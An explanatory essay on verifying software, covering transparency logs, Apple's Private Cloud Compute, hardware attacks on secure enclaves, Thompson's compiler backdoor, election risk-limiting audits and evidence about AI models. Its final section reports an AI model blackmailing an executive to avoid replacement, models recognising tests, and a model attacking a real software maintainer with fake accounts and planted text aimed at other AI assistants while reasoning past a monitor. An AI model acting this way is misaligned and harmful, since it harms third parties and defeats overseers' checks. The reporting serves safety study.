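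### A list that nobody can quietly change

The maker of a program could show researchers one list of approved versions and a customer a different one, or add a doctored version for a day and then delete it. A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but can't otherwise change without being detected.

The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose the log has eight entries and a phone is checking whether entry 3 is among them. The operator sends the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The phone hashes entry 3 itself, combines the result with these three in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. Doubling the log adds one hash, so for a log of a million entries (about 2^20) the operator sends about 20 hashes,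 or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Changing an old entry changes the root. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can detect a deletion. The operator could still maintain two logs and show them to different people, so users or independent witnesses need to compare roots. A log doesn't stop anyone from adding a bad version, but it keeps a permanent record, which helps only if somebody examines the entries.

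### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices run these checks automatically when they send data to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple wanted users to have more than its promise that nobody would read or keep their data.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone checks servers before sending them a request. The phone receives a list of available servers and checks each one's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. It also checks that each server's signed measurements match a release in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can read it. The phone leaves out the user's identity, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. This makes it hard for someone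 who has broken into one server to steer a particular person's requests there.

Apple publishes the runnable files of every Private Cloud Compute release. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the log's consistency and start a release in a simulated server on a Mac, where they can modify and debug it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish its files, and phones accept any release in the log. A faulty release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could study it.

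flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that PCC has no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that Apple's published source code is what runs. This gap is smaller than it sounds because researchers can analyse the runnable files directly, as Contag and colleagues did with engine firmware, although this takes much longer than reading source code.

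Users depend most on Apple itself. Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers and approves the software, so it could certify a server that signs false reports if it chose to. Its precautions protect better against a rogue employee or tampering during delivery. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components at the factory, checks the components again at the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process.

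In 2026 Apple fixed a fault that showed that a measurement can miss changes to a server. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reports that the researcher Drinor Selmanaj built an archive that wrote files outside its own folder when a simulated server unpacked it during start-up. He used it to add a configuration file that sent selected logs to his own computer. The logs contained the timing and length of requests but no text that users had written. The altered server matched a clean one in every attestation field he could inspect. If the benefits office kept its cap in a file that the chip did not measure, an intruder could change the cap in the same way without changing the chip's report.

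Since June 2026 Apple has also been extending PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple supplements those chips' protections with an append-only ledger of the machines and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation that rests on at least two independent makers. Researchers had already given Apple good reason to be cautious about relying on any single maker.

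### Cheap attacks on secure hardware

Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory with a method that is fast enough for large amounts of data but always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can't read the data but can tell when a value reappears at an address. Watching requires an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000.

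In 2025 a team at KU Leuven used a module that cost less than €50 to extract secrets from protected servers. Their attack, Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the current type, DDR5, with second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000, which they assembled with tweezers and a simple soldering iron (*TEE.fail*, 2026). The attacker also has to control the server's operating-system kernel (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but an enclave is supposed to protect secrets even from an attacker who does.

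Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate Intel's attestation reports. Intel's software signs with ECDSA, so, as with the YubiKey, they could calculate the key from a single signature once they knew the random number k used to make it. The software processes k a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group of bits. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software wrote the table, then used these records to identify the entries it read back, which gave them k and therefore the key.

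They could then sign false reports for software running unprotected on any computer, and the reports passed as coming from a fully updated machine. They also passed off the attestation of an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own. On AMD's latest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

A newer attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), needs no stolen key. It uses an interposer built from $159 of parts to make the memory ignore selected writes. The processor can confirm that data is encrypted but not that it is current, so it goes on using the old contents. The researchers used this to stop Intel's trusted software from clearing a table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach. Their own virtual machine, which could have contained any backdoor, then overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program,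 and Intel's system issued a valid report for it.

Some attacks need no physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

Intel and AMD usually respond to interposer attacks by saying that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) said this about TEE.fail, and according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies said it again in September 2026. After the first attacks in 2025, Intel suggested a stronger memory-integrity mode as additional protection, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge their own machine's measurement with that mode on. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the encryption in existing processors.

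The reply is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre, because *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker would struggle to install an interposer there. It does not help a family that wants evidence against the benefits office, if the office owns the server and holds the key to the room. The office's reports would be more convincing if it rented the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the payments, though the family would then be relying on that company's guards. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves now check where a machine is located, or accept reports only from listed processors.

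### AI audits inside an enclave

An auditor who tests an AI model wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the questions and the weights inside an enclave. The auditor and the developer each check the enclave's report before sending the enclave their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a log, with a signed statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, each answer comes with evidence that it came from the model that was tested.

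Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could not use a graphics processor, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on an ordinary graphics processor. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics processor. They cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable machine without one and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the machine without an enclave. They expect enclaves that include graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

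Compressing the model to fit it into memory lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally safe. The customer also has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the enclave and the cloud. Repeating the audit on other makers' hardware would make the customer less dependent on Amazon, but every extra enclave would hold the secret weights, and a breach of any one could leak them.

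*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) predicted that the overhead would limit such audits to a few critical systems, because the developer must also answer every customer from an enclave. It also said it was unclear whether enclaves would stop an auditor from smuggling the weights out. If enclaves with graphics processors do reduce the overhead to five, it will matter less, but a trustworthy score will still be only as informative as the test that produced it.

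### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a way to deceive anyone who relies on reading source code. His method uses the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so an older copy of the compiler translates each new version.

Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed the result and restored the original source. The source of both programs was then clean, but the installed compiler inserted both changes into every new compiler it built from that source. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust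 code that you did not totally create yourself."

A reproducible build doesn't by itself protect against a tampered compiler, because everybody who uses that compiler gets the same tampered file. The proof of CompCert doesn't protect against one either, because another compiler has to translate CompCert before it can run. According to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*, Thompson did carry out the attack, and a colleague noticed it because a small mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. In 2015, doctored copies of Apple's programming tools added hidden code to iPhone apps whose source was clean, although that attack did not reproduce itself.

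The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling. An office that suspects its compiler and has the compiler's source can compile that source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no trap, the final file should match it bit for bit, because both were built from the same source by compilers that follow that source. A trap would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trap. The comparison works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, as reproducible builds also require.

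Other programmers try to rely on as little existing software as possible. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building software, reduced the starting point for their compilers to a 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand. It builds a slightly more capable program, which builds the next, up to a modern C compiler. They still need an existing kernel and some other tools to run the steps.

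Thompson warned that the trap could also be in the microcode that controls a processor, where it would be "almost impossible to detect". Recompiling on that processor would not reliably expose it. An office can repeat the build on processors from different makers and compare the resulting files. To escape detection, an attacker would then have to plant matching traps in all of the processors.

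## Checking results instead of software: elections

Election officials can avoid most questions about compilers and chips by checking the result the voting software produces instead of verifying the software. They have a special reason to want such a check, because the ballot is secret. A bank customer who suspects a mistake can compare the statement with old receipts, but officials can't ask voters afterwards how they voted or give them receipts that show it. If a paperless machine records the wrong vote, there is no other record of what the voter chose.

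### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". In the published version, Rivest (2008) suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all of the system's software. If the adversary could change the winner without leaving evidence, the system is software-dependent. Finding the bad code doesn't count as evidence, because complex software is too difficult to examine reliably.

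A paperless touch-screen machine fails this test. A system that scans hand-marked paper ballots passes, because people can count the same ballots by hand. It can also meet a stronger standard, which requires that officials can correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. They do this by replacing the scanner's total with the hand count.

Some cryptographic voting systems let people check an election result without relying on a hand count. Each voter takes home a receipt that helps confirm that the system recorded the vote correctly but does not reveal the vote. Anyone can then detect whether votes are missing or the official tally is wrong.

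The definition requires only that a check is possible, so a scanner system is software-independent even if officials never check the ballots. Verified Voting, an American organisation that campaigns for checkable elections, quotes the formula "evidence = auditability + auditing" from the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner.

### A risk-limiting audit, worked through

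Counting every ballot by hand would show who won, but it is usually more work than necessary. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and stop when the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop early when the reported winner lost, whatever caused the wrong result.

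Suppose the scanners report that Alice beat Bob by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The auditors start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 for each ballot they draw for Alice and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for each one for Bob. They stop and confirm Alice's win if the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the race was really a tie. Half of the ballots drawn would then be for Alice on average, so the average multiplier would be

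0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1

In a tie, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, quitting at £20 would turn £1 into more than £1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. The chance of wrongly confirming Alice is therefore at most 5 per cent, however many ballots the auditors draw. If Bob won, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is even smaller. If Alice's true share were 49 per cent, the score would typically fall to about 0.001 after 1,000 ballots.

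If the scanners were right, the score grows slowly. In logarithms, a ballot for Alice adds 0.0953 and a ballot for Bob subtracts 0.1054, so the average gain per ballot is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.005

The score has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the auditors need about 3/0.005 = 600 ballots on average. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives the general approximation as 2·ln(1/α)/m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin between the candidates. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of ballots needed. A five-point margin takes about 2,400 ballots, and a one-point margin about 60,000.

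The size of the electorate hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, because each draw has a 55 per cent chance of showing Alice's name whether the election is in a town or a whole country. Luck matters more, since the audit would end after 32 ballots if all of them were for Alice, but 600 ballots are enough only a little more than half the time. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, a 90 per cent chance of finishing the audit of a ten-point race in one round required about 2,000 ballots, whether 100,000 or 10 million people had voted.

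In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) applied this kind of audit to 255 statewide presidential contests from 1992 to 2008. The median expected sample size would have been 307 ballots.

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the scanner keeps a record of how it read each one. They can then compare each ballot they draw with the scanner's record of it, and every match is evidence that the scanner works, whichever candidate the vote was for. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives figures for audits with and without these records at a risk limit of 10 per cent. The table assumes two candidates and a valid vote on every ballot.

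| Winner's share | Expected sample when auditors only read ballots | Sample when they compare each ballot with the scanner's reading and find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 120 | 24 |
| 55 per cent | 480 | 48 |
| 52 per cent | 3,860 | 120 |

Errors make a comparison audit longer. In the 55 per cent race, finding one ballot that was marked for the loser but that the scanner counted for the winner adds 70 ballots to the sample. Comparison also requires officials to find particular sheets among thousands or millions, and linking each sheet to a computer record makes it harder to keep votes secret.

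If the scanners named the wrong winner, a risk-limiting audit with a 5 per cent risk limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the error. People often misread the risk limit as the chance that the final outcome is wrong. But if the scanners named the right winner, the audit cannot make the outcome wrong, because only an accurate full hand count can change it.

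### Colorado and the states that followed

Colorado passed its audit law in 2009 but did not hold the first audit under that law until November 2017, because the technology took years to develop. Officials roll ten-sided dice 20 times in public to produce a starting number. A published algorithm turns this number into a list of ballots to audit, so anyone can confirm the selection, much as in a verifiable lottery. Observers still have to watch the auditors to confirm that they pull exactly those ballots.

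Teams with members from both main parties then compare the paper ballots with the scanners' readings. CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022) put the risk limit at about 3 per cent and reported that no audit had yet led to a full recount. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024), no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy that the voting system caused. The small discrepancies that do occur usually result from auditors' mistakes.

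These audits take little work. In the July 2026 audit of Colorado's primary, Boulder County checked 289 of about 100,000 ballots and found no discrepancies, according to the county's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). Colorado completed another audit after the November general election, in which 2.74 million people voted, and certified the results on 27 November, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026). The statewide audit covers the statewide contests and one target contest in each county, so it provides less evidence about the many other local races.

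Other states have adopted audits of varying strength. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, under laws from 2021. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) puts the reported margin at nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. By the formula above, an audit of a 12-point margin would need only about 400 ballots at a 5 per cent risk limit.

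After Georgia's June 2026 runoff, officials hand-counted 401 batches of ballots, and the results matched the machine count on more than 99.99 per cent of votes, according to the state's announcement (*Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, The Citizen, 2026). Before the audit, an official posted the SHA-256 fingerprint of the machine tally file on social media, so anyone can check that the state did not change the tallies after learning which batches the auditors would count.

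Wyoming lawmakers instead required counties to hand-count 5 per cent of the ballots in certain races in 2026. All 23 counties confirmed the machines' accuracy. Auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to their own counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). The audit cost little, with four counties reporting between $70 and $500. But a fixed percentage does not adjust for the margin. Counting 5 per cent of 100,000 ballots is far more than is needed to confirm a landslide, but may be too little when a few hundred votes separate the candidates.

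### The federal guidelines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) publishes voting system guidelines that are voluntary unless a state makes them binding. The first version, from 2005, encouraged but did not require paper records that voters could check (EAC, 2025). In 2007 an advisory committee recommended requiring software independence, and the commission did so when it adopted version 2.0 in 2021.

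Makers now have to explain how their products comply. VotingWorks' *Software Independence* says that voters mark paper ballots by hand, without software, and that VotingWorks' scanners record how they read each ballot so that auditors can check it. Compliance is harder to judge if a computer prints the ballot. Verified Voting objected that neither the requirement nor the commission's instructions for testing it addressed whether voters can in practice check the paper, and called this "a serious omission".

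### When the paper is wrong

An audit compares the announced result with the paper record, so its conclusion is reliable only if that record is. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. They recommend a separate check of seals, storage and ballot counts before the audit begins.

Careful storage doesn't help if the paper ballots were wrong from the start. Many American polling places use ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the choices a voter makes on a touch screen. Malicious software could display the right choices and print different ones. Every later audit of the paper would then confirm the false result, unless voters noticed the errors.

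In 2019 researchers at the University of Michigan set up mock polling places in two public libraries to test whether voters would notice altered printouts of their ballots. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues) reports that 241 people voted on real machines that the team had modified to change one contest on every printout. Of the 91 who got no special prompting, 40 per cent looked at the printout for at least two seconds and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

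A sign asking voters to check their ballots made no significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group did not notice it. Reminders from a poll worker after printing raised the reporting rate to 14 per cent. One voter replied to the reminder, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." The rate was highest, at 86 per cent, when voters carried a list of candidates to vote for and a poll worker asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. That group had only 21 people, and the rate was 38.5 per cent in a similar group that heard a different reminder.

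Bernhard and colleagues also calculated how many complaints an attack would cause. Suppose a million people vote on such devices and the margin is half a percentage point, or 5,000 votes. The attacker must switch 2,500 votes to reach a tie. If 6.6 per cent of the affected voters notice and correct their ballots, the attacker must alter about 2,680 printouts, and about 180 people complain across the whole state, few enough that officials would probably overlook them. If 86 per cent notice, the attacker must alter almost 18,000 printouts, and more than 15,000 people complain, which officials would probably notice.

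Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), psychologists at Rice University, thought that the low rates understated voters' abilities. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, they reported a similar experiment with 108 people, in which 76 per cent of those who examined the printout spotted the changes. They attributed most of the problem to people not looking at the printout.

Researchers told all 64 participants in a follow-up study to look for errors. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of 99.8 per cent over 1,440 contests. That figure overstates how well participants detected errors, because most of the contests were unaltered and easy to get right. If the participants were split evenly between the versions of the test, the researchers had altered 224 contests and participants missed three, which is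 still a detection rate of almost 99 per cent. Participants took 57 seconds on average to check a ballot with five contests and nearly four minutes for one with 40.

Real voters spend much less time checking. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks of an actual polling place. Half of the voters did not inspect their printouts, and the other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. Even at the faster of the two laboratory speeds, checking 18 contests would take about 100 seconds.

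The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree on the remedy. Kortum and colleagues want officials to find ways to make people check. They cite computer scientist Dan Wallach's argument that a single voter who catches a machine cheating can prompt officials to isolate and examine it. In *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019), Wallach also argues that election administrators can gain confidence in the machines by auditing them.

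Officials could audit the machines by casting practice votes on a few of them during the election, but Rivest points out that an accomplice could signal to malicious code which votes were real, so that it cheated only on those. A voter's complaint is also weak evidence, because officials can't tell whether the machine cheated or the voter is mistaken or lying. Even if officials become convinced that the machines cheated, they can't tell from the paper who won, so they may have to rerun the election. Rivest classed these devices as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would be observant, and thought that more voter education might be necessary if they were not. The experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption.

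Hand-marked ballots avoid this attack, although people also make mistakes with a pen, and some disabled voters can't use one. A sensible compromise is to offer the devices to voters who need them. In Maryland, where most people mark ballots by hand, only 1.8 per cent of voters used a device. If the number of ballots printed by the devices is less than half the winning margin, misprinting can't change the winner.

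Everyone who votes in person in Georgia still uses a ballot-marking device, and scanners count the votes from a printed QR code that people can't read. AP's *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reports that a 2024 law would have ended counting from QR codes in July 2026, but lawmakers found no replacement in time and postponed the change to 2028. Auditors who read the printed names can catch a code that doesn't match them, but not an error that the machine printed in both.

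### Which other systems allow such a check

This kind of check requires a record of the right answer that the software could not have altered, and somebody has to compare the result with that record while the result can still be corrected. A benefits office can meet these conditions because the household knows what it claimed and the cap is public. If the office keeps the original claim forms, an auditor can recompute any payment without looking at the program.

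But the auditor can't rely on samples as small as those used in elections. A few misread ballots don't matter if the right candidate wins, but every wrong payment matters to someone. Recomputing 600 random payments would almost certainly miss the rogue line, so the office would have to recompute every payment with a separately written program, which is easy for a calculation this simple.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A proof checker can confirm a proof without anyone examining the person or program that found it. Similarly, on-road emission tests can measure exhaust gas directly, without anyone examining the engine software.

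Some parts of an election fail the conditions. Rivest's example is the electronic poll book, a computerised list that staff use to check voters in. If it keeps no paper record, nobody can confirm that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. The Horizon cases went wrong partly because the courts also had no independent record, in that case of the transactions.

In other systems, checking the results can miss a failure or find it too late. A chip that leaks its secret key still produces correct signatures, so checking them does not reveal the leak. When the French family-benefits agency uses a score to choose which files to inspect, it learns whether those files contained overpayments, but it can't tell what it missed in the others unless it also inspects some of them at random. An instrument can measure the dose from a radiotherapy machine, but the patient may already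 have received it.

Software-dependent voting systems still need evidence about the software itself. Rivest thought it reasonable to ban them. If officials considered one anyway, he wanted its maker to publish the source code, supply a formal proof of correctness (perhaps at one of the two highest Common Criteria levels), and make it possible to prove that the machine was running the approved version.

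## Evidence about AI models: tests, internal measurements and outside review

Rivest wanted several kinds of evidence from the makers of software-dependent systems, but the developer of an AI model can usefully supply only proof of which version is running. Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to read households' letters and decide which households are exempt from the cap. The developer wrote a training procedure that adjusted the model's billions of weights until its answers scored well, so no programmer wrote the rule that the model applies. A reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the weights. Nobody can prove that the model judges letters correctly, because nobody has a precise specification of a correct judgement. A commitment to the weights, or a signed report from a chip, can show that the office used the same model for every household, but not how the model will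 treat the next letter.

The claims people want to make about AI models are also harder to support. "The program never pays more than the cap" is an absence claim that can be proved in a few lines. But regulators and developers now want to know that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it picked up in training and pursues without revealing it.

### What the European and Californian laws require

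Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines for breaching them. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

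California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model escaping its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

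Both laws require an assessment, but the developer largely decides what evidence to put in it and does not have to prove that the model has no hidden objective. Californians get a published account with penalties for lying, which is more than the American attestation form offered, but they cannot repeat the tests behind the account.

### What a clean test record shows

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that laws like these presume evidence that outsiders can't obtain. Both work at Lexsi Labs, a company that develops methods for explaining AI models, so the remedy they propose is close to their own work.

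They listed 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and voluntary codes. Seventeen came from 13 jurisdictions and four were for comparison, such as a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. For each one, Seth and Sankarapu asked how much access to a model its accepted evidence assumes, on a five-step scale that starts with sending the model questions and continues through documents and internal activity to full access to weights and training data. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They rated 16 instruments amber, meaning that special access arrangements could close the gap, and three red, meaning that nobody has deployed the necessary access widely. Singapore's testing scheme was partly green, and they left a UN resolution unrated. (Their text mentions four red rows, but it counts the vetoed bill twice.)

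Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that much of this is judgement. They had to decide what access evaluators can be expected to get and whether a gap can be closed, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. For example, Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access rating, questions plus documents, but Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red. SB 53 is red because they read its risk reports as meaningful only if developers can show, among other things, that their models have no hidden objectives. A reader who takes the law to require an honest account of the developer's own assessment would rate it differently.

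How they match claims to evidence doesn't depend on those ratings. They accept behavioural evidence for bias, the presence of an ability, and robustness to specified inputs. For the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they also want evidence from inside the model, because a model that hides an objective can still pass behavioural tests.

Putting numbers on this shows how much depends on the hiding. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one passes the tests, and a model with one passes with probability q. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden objective is

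0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If q is 0.05, the suspicion falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If q is 0.9, it falls only to 9 per cent. If the model always recognises a test and behaves well in it, q is 1 and the suspicion stays at 10 per cent, however many tests the model passes. So tests can be evidence for an absence claim only when the assessor has grounds to believe that q is low.

### Models that notice the test

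Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and researchers began to measure it systematically in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. In the same year, Anthropic researchers put their model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

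The best recent measurements come from an investigation into a real accident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it asked Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic releases only to selected partners, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, an attack that failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and left text intended to trick other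 AI coding assistants.

Throughout, the model had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. If it had reasonably mistaken a real person for a simulated one, the fault would lie mostly with the test's designers. The institute's researchers replayed the run to check whether it had (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, the software that runs a model periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly called people simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They tested nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces, and let the model continue 25 times at each, with another program imitating the internet.

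Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it took only about four additions for it to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This result depends somewhat on the question, as the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

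Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let it continue, which the researchers call a form of "motivated reasoning". This also weakens the evidence from monitoring software, which developers use to read the reasoning that models write while working. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident of its own, because the written reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

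The institute built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same, and ran eight models through them two to five times each. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When models held back, it read their reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
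| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have clean records, but neither record is strong evidence that the model would never attack. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack when an attack looks easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons. By the rule of three, 300 independent clean runs would put its failure rate below about 1 per cent, but its runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 300 independent trials. The newer Anthropic models also recognised the purpose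 of the exercise much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends) in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the later models behave better or have become better at spotting such tests.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree over whether better training explains the improvement. The published numbers fit both positions.

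A model may also misbehave because it treats its environment as simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so the 32 per cent figure may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this while attacking a real person, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 per cent of a sample of its staff's ordinary work with a model.

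The trusted base of these results includes the AI model Opus 5, which ran the simulated scenarios, classified the transcripts and was also one of the eight models tested. Much of the other evidence is what the models wrote about themselves, which the researchers could not independently verify.

### Measurements from inside the model

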